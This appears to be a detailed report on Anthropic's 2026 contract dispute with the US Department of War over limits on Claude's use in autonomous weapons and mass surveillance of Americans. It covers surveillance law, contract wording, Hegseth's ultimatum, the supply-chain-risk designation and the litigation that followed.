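The Department did not appear interested in these weapons, which made it harder to defend its position on the basis of practical need. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic agreed with 98 or 99 percent of the military's uses and that he knew of no real case of a user running into either redline. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. But these facts also weaken Anthropic's position, because if nobody was about to put Claude in such a weapon,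 the company was risking its whole relationship with the Department over a hypothetical use.

The most promising compromise would have built on the reliability argument. A contract could have barred Claude from fully autonomous weapons until it passed a test both sides had agreed on, with the bar then lifting automatically. Anthropic would have kept its technical limit, and the Department would have known how to end it. But the Department would still have had to accept a contractual restriction until Claude passed, and Anthropic would have had to allow the use afterwards even if Anthropic's staff still objected.

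The Department could also have written Directive 3000.09, as it stood in 2026, into the contract. That would have protected Anthropic if the policy were later weakened, but it would not have kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, which the directive allows.

Anthropic said the language the Department sent in the last days before Hegseth's deadline "made virtually no progress" on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). Michael wrote in his 4 March email that the two sides were close, which suggests that he may have been more flexible about wording than his stated principle allowed.

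Amodei agreed with part of that principle. He told CBS that a private company could not decide these questions in the long run and that Congress should set the rules, though he thought it was slow to act. Until there was a law, Michael believed the Department was free to choose, while Amodei believed the contract was the only place to set a limit.

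## What divided the two sides on surveillance of Americans?

The two sides disagreed about whether the many surveillance laws Congress has passed were enough. The Department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it did not want to do it. Amodei answered that some of it was legal, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. This dispute was less hypothetical than the one over weapons, because parts of the Department already buy data on Americans in bulk.

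### Why a promise to act lawfully was not enough for Amodei

The government can collect or buy some information about Americans without a warrant, and Amodei based his argument on this. According to Dellinger, he told Michael that "all lawful uses" would not work for Anthropic because US law allows domestic surveillance.

He then argued that AI makes the same information far more revealing. Judge Lin quotes Anthropic's view that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A record that a phone was in a certain shop at noon reveals almost nothing. Even billions of such records were fairly harmless in practice, because no agency had enough analysts to go through them. If Claude can go through them all, the government can compile a file on everyone in them without collecting anything new and without Congress changing any law. The Department could therefore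 do what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance while keeping its promise to act lawfully.

Amodei explained this objection more concretely in his public statement of 26 February, which Anthropic published on its website. In a passage quoted in a Just Security article on surveillance law, he said that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of any person's life. This objection covered only domestic surveillance, and the statement supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

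Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an analyst with no improper aim might ask Claude to find out who a foreign arms dealer has been dealing with. Claude might then work through the dealer's contacts, then their contacts, and return files on 40 Americans the analyst never asked about.

A better model would be less likely to collect too much by accident, just as it would be less likely to attack the wrong target. But it would also be better at building profiles, so the legal argument gets stronger as Claude gets more capable. Requiring Claude to pass a test might have settled the weapons dispute, but it would not have helped settle the dispute over surveillance.

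### What the law allows

Articles about the dispute often mention Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and purchases of commercial data. The email passages that Judge Lin quotes in her account of the talks, and those in the press summaries, refer to the law in general and name no statute. Amodei's public statement used purchases as its example, so it is safer to treat purchased data as the gap he had in mind, and Section 702 as a subject that other writers have connected with it.

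#### Purchased data

Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they look at. Companies called data brokers gather these records, combine them with credit files and public records, and sell them. The government is a large customer.

The details of the Department's purchases come from ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), with which two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported Anthropic in its parallel case in Washington. It is a piece of advocacy, but much of its evidence comes from the government's own memos and letters:

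- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a memo of January 2021 that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. It keeps the data in a separate database, and analysts need only the approval of the agency's own officials to search it.
- US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and follow one of them to see where else it has been.
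- Military customers bought location data from a company called X-Mode, which paid app developers to put its code in their apps. These included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.
- Five parts of the Department, including the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, bought access to "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. One of the five was the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which had also given Anthropic its Top Secret clearance.

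The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government usually needs one to get a person's location history from a phone company. In that case, the government had compelled the company to hand over the records. Intelligence agencies have treated buying similar records on the open market as different, and the Supreme Court had not ruled on such purchases when Michael and Amodei were negotiating. Federal statutes leave the same gap. The Stored Communications Act restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it usually doesn't cover a broker that gets its data from a weather app.

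The government itself has recognized the problem. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence concluded in January 2022 that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives". It also observed that no one would ever have let the government make billions of people carry tracking devices.

#### Section 702

Section 702, by contrast, lets the government target foreigners abroad and obtain their communications without a court order for each person, as Goitein (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Congress passed it in 2008. When an American emails one of those foreigners, the government collects that email too, which is why the law comes up in arguments about domestic surveillance.

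Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves categories of targets for this collection, and phone and email companies then have to turn over the data. Buying data from brokers requires no such approval. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the court last gave its approval in March 2026. The think tank says the collection runs on those approvals, so it does not stop as soon as the statute expires.

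Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed Claude to analyze data collected on foreigners under Section 702, since that is foreign intelligence. It is less clear whether Claude could also have searched the same data for information about Americans. That would have depended on how many Americans the search covered and how the contract defined "mass".

### The Department's answer

The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", Fox News reported. As with weapons, Michael held that the government, not a supplier, should have the final say, according to a person who described the talks to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

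Together these statements make a fairly strong argument. A contract does not need to forbid surveillance that is already illegal, and a supplier should not forbid surveillance that Congress and the courts have so far left legal. Congress has known for years that defense agencies buy location data, because senators asked about it and the Department confirmed it in writing in December 2023. A company that bans the practice by contract is making national policy on a question that elected lawmakers have considered but not acted on. Even if Anthropic's employees choose a sensible limit this time, voters could not remove them for choosing a bad one.

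The Department's own 2016 manual also sets out how its intelligence agencies may handle information about Americans, and the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework on commercial data in 2024. An analyst may not search for a former girlfriend, for example, just because the agency already has the data.

But Parnell's parenthetical remark that mass surveillance is illegal is true only in a narrow sense. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance" mostly as intercepting communications, or using devices to watch people where the government would need a warrant. Buying a file from a data broker does not fit that definition. Amodei could therefore say that the law allows mass surveillance, and both men could be right about the kind they had in mind.

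The courts are also a weaker check on surveillance than on most government actions, because people rarely learn that an agency has looked at their records. If nobody can prove that they were watched, judges may never decide whether the surveillance was legal. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), for example, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications.

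In the meantime, the government's own lawyers decide what counts as lawful, and they have sometimes read the law very broadly. From 2006, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The government's lawyers relied on a statute that let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the surveillance court secretly agreed with them. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorized the program. If the agency had used Claude to analyze those records under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Department would have considered that use lawful for nine years.

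Michael could have cited the same case for his side, since the appeals court ruled against the program and Congress ended it that year without a software company having to step in. But the program had run for seven years before the public learned of it, and then only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the documents.

### The clauses and the phrase on bulk data

Neither side's full surveillance clause is public, but press accounts give some of the wording. Anthropic began with its usage policy's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and at some point its draft also limited "analysis of bulk acquired data". Circlo, citing the Financial Times, gives this wording. Coinlive gives it as "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", which would also cover buying the data. The first version is probably closer to the contract, because Claude would analyze the data regardless of who bought it.

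The Department began with "all lawful uses" and no exceptions, but later seems to have been willing to include some wording about surveillance. Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, a copy of a press account of the talks, describes wording with phrases like "as appropriate", which suggested that the terms could change with the administration's reading of a situation. To take an invented example, adding that phrase to a ban on mass surveillance, so that the Department "will, as appropriate, refrain from using Claude for mass surveillance", would let the Department decide when to refrain. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained of such "legalese" in the last draft as well.

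In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Department had proposed removing the phrase on bulk data in the last stage of the talks, and he presented this as the last obstacle to a deal. He was writing to his own employees after the negotiation had failed, and he had a strong reason to show that it had failed over something important. The account that Briefly copied is consistent with his. According to that account, Anthropic learned on the afternoon of 27 February that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data on Americans, which could include their web searches, movements and credit-card transactions. But the account describes what Anthropic learned and how its leaders reacted, so it may also come from people at Anthropic and is weak confirmation.

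If Amodei was right, both sides had clear reasons not to yield on the phrase "analysis of bulk acquired data". "Bulk acquired" describes data gathered without first choosing whose to collect, such as data from every phone in a city. "Analysis" extends the limit to data the Department already has. A ban on collection alone would have had little effect on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which already had a database of Americans' locations and needed only a better way to search it. Without the phrase, the contract could still have contained the words "mass surveillance", but the Department could have replied that studying records it had lawfully bought was not surveillance.

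The Department also had a reasonable objection to the phrase. Intelligence agencies get much of their information in bulk, including satellite images, shipping records and the internet traffic of foreign countries. Read by itself, the phrase would have barred Claude from using any of it, though Anthropic cannot have meant that, since its policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and the rest of the clause presumably confined the limit to Americans. Even with that limit, it was unclear how the clause applied to data that mixed Americans with foreigners. Records of phones that have passed through an airport in Istanbul will include some American tourists' phones, and a careful Pentagon lawyer would want to know whether that put the whole file off limits.

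### An example: the phone records of one city

Suppose a broker sells the Department a year of location records for 500,000 phones in an American city. The file lists a number for each phone but no names.

Leaving names out of location data offers little protection. A federal appeals court noted in 2021, in a case about aerial surveillance of Baltimore, that a few points from someone's movements are almost always enough to identify them. A phone that is at one house at night and at one school during the day probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house.

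The amount of work involved used to protect the residents. If an analyst needed half an hour to identify one owner and describe their habits, the whole city would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. The Department would therefore look at only a few people, and it would need some reason to pick them. With enough computing power, many copies of Claude could work through the city at the same time.

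Ordinary software can already do part of this. It can find where each phone is overnight, and Locate X could show where a particular phone had been. Claude would take over the work that has needed a person, such as reading someone's public posts, connecting them with web records, working out why they visit a certain building every Thursday, and writing it all up. The ACLU and CDT similarly write that AI can combine different types of data and search them faster than human analysts ever could.

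The two contracts would treat four uses of the file like this:

| What the Department asks Claude to do | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Count the phones that cross each bridge per hour, to plan an evacuation | Allows it | Probably allows it, although a literal reading of the bulk-data phrase would bar it |
| Follow the phone of one suspected foreign spy, with a court order | Allows it | Probably allows it, because the Department chose one person in advance |
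| Find every phone that was near an airbase on the nights when drones flew over it, and identify the owners | Allows it if it meets the Department's intelligence rules | Probably bars it, because Claude would search everyone's records to find a few people |
| Write a profile of every resident, with their home, job, friends, doctor and place of worship | Allows it if the Department's lawyers find a lawful purpose | Bars it |

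Amodei was worried about the last task. The Department's defenders would say that its lawyers would never approve it, since the Department's rules require an intelligence purpose and no such purpose covers a whole city. They may well be right, but the protection would then depend on the Department's rules and its lawyers' judgment, and the Department can change both without asking Anthropic or, in most cases, Congress.

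The airbase is a harder case, and Michael has the stronger argument there. Someone is flying drones over a base, the list might lead to them, and a human analyst with Locate X could already make that list. Anthropic's clause would only have stopped the Department from making it with Claude. The Department could have used other software or another company's model, so the residents would have gained little privacy and the analysts would have had a worse tool.

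That objection applies to the whole clause, since a limit on one supplier cannot close a gap in the law. Amodei could reply that Anthropic is responsible for what Claude does, even if someone else would do the same thing. In late February he had some hope that other suppliers would follow. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that OpenAI would push for the same limits. Nolan also reported that more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

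### How much of the gap was about wording?

Part of the dispute was about wording. Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, and Nolan suggested at the time that the dispute could come down to how each defined "surveillance". The two sides could have fixed several problems by drafting more carefully. One sentence could have allowed totals that identify nobody, such as the bridge count, and another could have allowed foreign data that happens to include some Americans, such as the tourists in Istanbul. They could also have deleted "as appropriate".

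The definition of surveillance determined whether the Department could use Claude on purchased data about Americans. If the word covered only what was already illegal, the clause added no limit beyond "all lawful uses", whereas a definition that included the analysis of lawfully bought records would have required the Department to give up something its agencies could otherwise do. No wording could satisfy both sides on that point, though vague wording might have let them sign and argue about it later.

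OpenAI's contract may be an example of this. OpenAI agreed to let the Department use its models for all lawful purposes, but its spokesman told The Intercept that the agreement also rules out "mass domestic surveillance". Both statements can be true if the ban covers only surveillance that the law already forbids. thezvi argued in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that the legal language OpenAI had made public offered almost no protection. The contract papers The Intercept obtained do not settle the matter, because the government blacked out large parts of them, including an entire section on "System Oversight".

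The OpenAI agreement also suggests that the Department could accept a contract containing the words "mass surveillance." If so, its objection to supplier limits was less absolute than Michael's statements implied, and the Department may have objected to the phrase on bulk data because that wording was specific.

The Department's motive for wanting the phrase removed is uncertain. It may have planned to use Claude on bulk data about Americans, as Anthropic suspected. It may have had no such plan and wanted to avoid a precedent, or its lawyers may have feared that the phrase would also restrict foreign intelligence work. The purchases make the first explanation more plausible, but they do not show that anyone meant to give the data to Claude.

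Anthropic could not have checked whether the Department was obeying even a perfect clause, since the company cannot see what the Department does with the model. This is a bigger weakness for surveillance than for weapons, because an illegal strike leaves wreckage and witnesses, while a database search may leave only a log entry that outsiders never see. Specific wording would still have helped, because an agency's lawyers usually read the contract before a new program starts. They can argue that a program isn't "mass surveillance," but if the contract forbids "analysis of bulk acquired data," they have to say no to a program that does this or ask for a change.

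Police who wanted to know which phones had been near a crime have asked a judge for a "geofence warrant", which covers a particular place and time. A compromise might have used a similar rule, with the contract letting Claude identify Americans in bulk data only when a court had approved the search. The Department could then have looked for the drone operators near the airbase, but it could not have profiled the city. It would also have needed a judge's permission for searches that its own officials can now approve, and Michael objected to rules stricter than those Congress has imposed.

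## How did Defense Secretary Hegseth end the talks?

Hegseth ended the talks in four days. On 24 February 2026, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on Thursday evening. On Friday afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal designation the following week, and it covered much less than he had announced.

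### The meeting of 24 February

Hegseth brought Michael and four other senior officials, including his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and the Pentagon's top lawyer, Earl Matthews, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei came with Heck.

In Heck's account, which Judge Lin summarizes, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about weapons and surveillance "understandable". He then said the Department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the Department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or that anyone might have tampered with it.

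A senior defense official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it "cordial". The Associated Press's source also described the tone as cordial and said Amodei did not change his position on either redline.

Hegseth also brought up the Maduro raid. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's use in the raid. Amodei denied this and said the two companies had discussed only routine operations. Hegseth said he would not let any company object to individual uses.

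Hegseth ended the meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not agree by the deadline, the Department would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth runs only one department, so he needed the president to carry out the threat about other agencies. He may have already discussed a wider ban with the White House or assumed that Trump would support one.

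His remark about other vendors was partly a bluff. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". xAI had recently signed a contract to put its model, Grok, on classified systems, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. The Pentagon was also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI about classified work.

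### Two threats that pointed in opposite directions

The Defense Production Act lets the president compel private companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. It has rarely used the law against a company that openly objects. A senior defense official told Axios that the Pentagon wanted to use the law to get a version of Claude without its safeguards.

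It is hard to say whether this would have worked. One defense consultant suggested that Anthropic could argue in court that the law covers commercially available products, whereas Claude Gov was custom software for sensitive government work. Changing how Claude behaved would also have been harder than changing the usage policy, a contract term that Anthropic could simply drop. Judge Lin explained that developers cannot update Claude like conventional software and have to train a replacement, so the government would have had to order Anthropic's own researchers to build a model they thought dangerous.

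In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They would also have had conflicting effects. A supply-chain designation removes a company's products from sensitive systems because someone might use them for sabotage. An order under the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in those systems and made Anthropic produce more of it, which would have been a strange response if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would corrupt its model.

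Hegseth could have answered that he was offering alternatives, and that relying on an uncooperative supplier for something essential is a security risk. That dependence was a real problem for the Department, and it would explain why he wanted to either control the supplier or get rid of it. But the risk that a supplier refuses to provide what the Department wants is different from the risk of sabotage. Judge Lin later counted the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that the Department did not really fear sabotage.

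### The Pentagon's last draft

The Pentagon sent Anthropic a last offer on the night of Wednesday, 25 February, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Michael described its main terms to CBS News. The Department would "put it in writing that we're specifically acknowledging" the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. It would also acknowledge its existing policies on autonomous weapons. The Department also invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board.

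CBS asked Michael why the Department would not write the two prohibitions into the contract. He replied that the law and Pentagon policy already barred those uses, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

Michael could reasonably see this as a concession. In the fall the Department had demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction, but now it was offering to mention both of Anthropic's concerns in the contract. The ethics board would also have given Anthropic a way to raise objections inside the Department.

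But acknowledging existing law adds no new restrictions, so the Department could still have used Claude on purchased data about Americans. If Michael meant that Pentagon policy forbids a machine to make the final targeting decision, he was also wrong, because Directive 3000.09 allows this with the Department's approval.

Dellinger reported that Amodei emailed Michael on 26 February to say the Department's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He was probably replying to the Wednesday draft. If Michael described that draft accurately, Amodei was right, because it replaced two prohibitions with two acknowledgments.

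Anthropic's public criticism was slightly different. According to Nolan, the company said the legal wording would have let the Department disregard the safeguards "at will", which implies that the draft contained some. The two complaints are compatible if Amodei was describing the effect of the clauses rather than their literal text.

Michael's appeal to trust also depended on who would decide what was lawful. The last draft would have left Anthropic relying on the Department's military lawyers. Fortune pointed out that the Department had taken steps to change the culture among those lawyers. Weeks after taking office, Hegseth had discussed the kind of legal advice he wanted.

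### The public refusal and Michael's attack

Around midday on Thursday, 26 February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell defended the demand on X. He called the request "simple" and "common-sense" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*) and wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate terms about "how we make operational decisions".

Amodei published his refusal that evening, about a day before the deadline. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request and that the threats did not change its position. He accepted that the Department could choose another contractor but hoped it would reconsider. If the Department did switch, Anthropic would keep its models available on the terms it had proposed "for as long as required".

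Amodei was therefore refusing new terms, not threatening to withdraw Claude from military operations. A private refusal would not have kept the dispute quiet, because Axios had reported the ultimatum on the day of the meeting. But by publishing his refusal before the deadline, Amodei made it harder for Hegseth to allow more time or compromise without appearing to give in.

By Friday morning, Michael had responded by publicly calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". In its complaint, Anthropic also quoted him as accusing Amodei of being "ok putting our nation's safety at risk". Nothing in the published emails is this hostile. At the time, Michael was the Department's main negotiator and still needed Amodei's agreement.

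Michael later gave Pirate Wires a different explanation for the breakdown. He said Anthropic "just couldn't get there" on the contract and had begun leaking the negotiations to attract OpenAI's researchers and consumers who opposed Trump. Anthropic may well have hoped its stand would make it more popular. But it had held both redlines for about two years before the dispute became public, so publicity cannot explain why it adopted them.

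The pressure also drew criticism in Congress. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said he was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was trying "to bully a leading U.S. company", according to Fortune. He wanted Congress to pass binding rules for AI in national security contracts. Amodei had expressed a similar view about who should set the limits in the long run.

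### The afternoon of 27 February

The two sides were apparently still negotiating on Friday afternoon. According to the press account that Briefly copied, Anthropic's leaders told Hegseth's team that they could not accept Claude being used on bulk data about Americans, and the deal failed.

At 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period, though Amodei had already offered that help more than once.

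Trump's order did not depend on Anthropic's answer to Hegseth. Even if Amodei had accepted every term after Trump posted it, Anthropic would still have lost its federal customers unless Trump changed his mind. The early announcement may have made little practical difference, since Amodei had already refused. But if anyone was still working on a compromise, the order left Anthropic with much less reason to accept one.

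Other agencies, none of them part of the contract negotiation, acted on the order at once, as Judge Lin recounts. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model.

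Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump, at around the time the deadline expired. He gave three orders:

- The Department was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- No contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.
- Anthropic was to continue serving the Department for no more than six months while it moved to another provider.

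The second order applied to far more than military work. Google, for example, had an AI agreement with the Department and owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Read literally, Hegseth's order required Google to end all business with Anthropic if it wanted to keep working for the military.

It also conflicted with the third order. If Palantir and the other contractors that supplied Claude to the Department had stopped all commercial activity with Anthropic that evening, they could not easily have kept supplying it for another six months.

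Anthropic responded the same day with its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, writing that neither the Department nor the White House had contacted it directly about the status of the talks. It promised to challenge any designation in court and told customers that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with it. At least some of the press accepted the ban as Hegseth had stated it. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from an interview hours after the post, describes the designation as one that "restricts military contractors from doing business" with Anthropic.

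OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, but the Department still needed time to replace Claude.

### The reasons the Department gave

Trump and Hegseth justified their orders mainly with arguments about who should control the military. Trump wrote that decisions about how it fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He also said the company was putting American lives at risk.

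Hegseth made the same argument in more detail, writing that the Department "must have full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. He said the company's real aim was to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces do. He attributed Anthropic's position to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good, and called the company's conduct "arrogance and betrayal".

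The argument about control is serious, and it supports refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Amodei had conceded this when he wrote that the Department could choose its contractors. But the argument does not justify requiring a company that makes parts for the Navy to also stop using Claude in its payroll office. Hegseth did not claim in the post that Anthropic might sabotage its models. The Department set out that concern in the Michael memo, dated three days later.

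### What the formal designation did

Hegseth signed two designations dated 3 March, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713. Anthropic received notice of both on 4 March. In the Section 3252 letter, he stated, as the statute requires, that excluding Anthropic was "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk" and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

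The Section 3252 designation barred Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from supplying products or services for purchases involving national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. In the broader Section 4713 designation, Hegseth applied every exclusion the law offers to all of Anthropic's products. In a court filing that Anthropic quotes, the Department said the effect was to bar Anthropic from supplying it and to bar contractors from using Claude "while working on Department contracts".

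Neither designation went as far as the posts:

| Use of Claude | Posts of 27 February | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the Department | Ends within six months | Excludes Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Excludes Anthropic from covered purchases generally |
| By contractors, on Department work | Banned with all other business | Excludes Anthropic as a subcontractor on those systems | Banned |
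| By contractors, on other work | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| By other federal agencies | Banned by Trump | Not covered | Not covered directly, but could lead to a wider exclusion |

The wider exclusion in the last row would come from an interagency council that manages supply-chain risks across the government. The Department has a seat on it, and Anthropic's lawyers warned that the designation could prompt the council to act.

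In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on 5 March, Amodei told customers that the letter had a "narrow scope" and left most of them unaffected. He was discussing Section 3252, so this was less reassuring for contractors that used Claude on Department work, because the other designation also covered that work. The same day, the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to add the restriction to all current and future contracts. (Anthropic's brief dates the memorandum 6 March.) The Department also canceled its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

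In court, the government read Hegseth's orders much more narrowly. Justice Department lawyers said that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Defense Department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They added that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. These statements abandoned the ban on "any commercial activity", but companies had already begun reconsidering their business with Anthropic.

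In an April order, the D.C. appeals court traced the Section 4713 designation to Anthropic's refusal in the negotiations. The order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation in August. The appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

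Hegseth had written on 27 February that his decision was final, but Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language on the day the letters arrived.

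## Why did Michael say a deal was "very close" after the designation?

Michael probably wrote that a deal was "very close" because he still wanted one and thought he could get it, although he had helped prepare the designation two days earlier. The Department was using Claude in a war and had nothing ready to replace it. It is much less clear whether Hegseth would have approved a deal. The talks ended within about a day, after someone leaked a memo in which Amodei had attacked OpenAI and the administration.

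### The order of events

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal, and Amodei wrote his memo to staff |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attacked Iran |
| 2 March | Michael finished his risk assessment, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic |
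| 4 March, morning | Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" |
| 4 March, 17 minutes later | The Information published Amodei's memo |
| 4 March, probably some hours later | Anthropic received Hegseth's letter |
| 5 March | Amodei apologized for the memo, and Michael announced that there was no active negotiation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued |

In the email, which Judge Lin quotes, Michael thanked Amodei for sending his last draft so quickly. Michael had gone over it with the Department's lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He hoped the new version would work "as I am running out of time".

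The 17-minute gap comes from *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, which also quotes the legal journalist Roger Parloff saying that Michael wrote "just hours before" Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. Hegseth had signed the papers the day before, so Parloff must mean when the letter arrived. If Parloff is right, Michael's email came first, then the leak, then the letter.

Michael must have known the designation was coming, because Hegseth's officials attached his risk assessment to their recommendation. The coming designation may be why he was running out of time. The war in Iran, then in its fifth day, was another reason to hurry. In All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), recorded the next evening, Michael named Central Command, which was running the war, among the commands Anthropic had sold to.

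### What the draft said

Michael appears to have attached new contract language to the email, but the text is not public. Parloff wrote that Michael was asking to change a prepositional phrase. According to AIChief, Heck told the court that "very close" referred to both autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei wrote on 5 March that the latest conversations had covered ways to serve the Department that "adhere to our two narrow exceptions", so he, at least, believed both redlines were still in the deal.

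A few added words can greatly change what a contract allows. Suppose the draft barred the Department from using Claude to analyze purchased data about Americans. Adding "in bulk" would narrow the ban but keep its main purpose, because the Department could look up one person but not profile a city. Adding "in violation of applicable law" would remove almost all of the ban, since buying the data is generally legal. In either case, Michael could have said honestly that he was asking for only a few words.

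The phrase was probably in the surveillance clause. In the leaked memo, Amodei named the wording on bulk data as the last obstacle, and Michael told All-In that the surveillance dispute had come down to bulk data too. He complained that Anthropic's wording would have made it a breach to look up one person's public LinkedIn page, and said he had asked to rewrite it. If that was still his objection on 4 March, a phrase like "in bulk" could have settled it. If he wanted to keep the option of analyzing whole databases, the two sides were no closer than they had been on 27 February.

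### The leaked memo and the end of the talks

Amodei had written his memo within a few hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth and the announcement of OpenAI's deal. The Information, which broke the story, described it as a "fiery 1,600-word memo". In it, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement with the Department "safety theater" and much of what the two had said about it "straight up lies". He told his staff that the administration disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its redlines.

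He also called OpenAI's employees "gullible", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, although many of them had signed open letters backing Anthropic's position. He accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "dictator-style praise to Trump".

When the memo leaked, the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute so that the military could keep using Claude, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*. People familiar with the administration told him the memo made officials furious and encouraged them to go through with the designation.

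The dates only partly support that account. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Judge Lin found no evidence that anyone in the government knew of the memo by then, so the leak cannot explain why he signed. It could explain why the letter went out on 4 March, if officials had been holding it back while Michael made a last attempt at a deal. But Hegseth had written to several congressional committees when he made the designation, which he is unlikely to have done if he meant to wait. Officials also had a reason to blame the memo, because doing so made the designation look like Amodei's fault.

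On the morning of 5 March, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was negotiating with the Pentagon again. Later that day, Amodei confirmed the designation and said the two sides had been having "productive conversations" for several days. He apologized for the tone of the memo, which he called an out-of-date assessment that did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He said Anthropic had not leaked the memo or asked anyone else to. He did not say which of his claims about OpenAI, if any, he was withdrawing.

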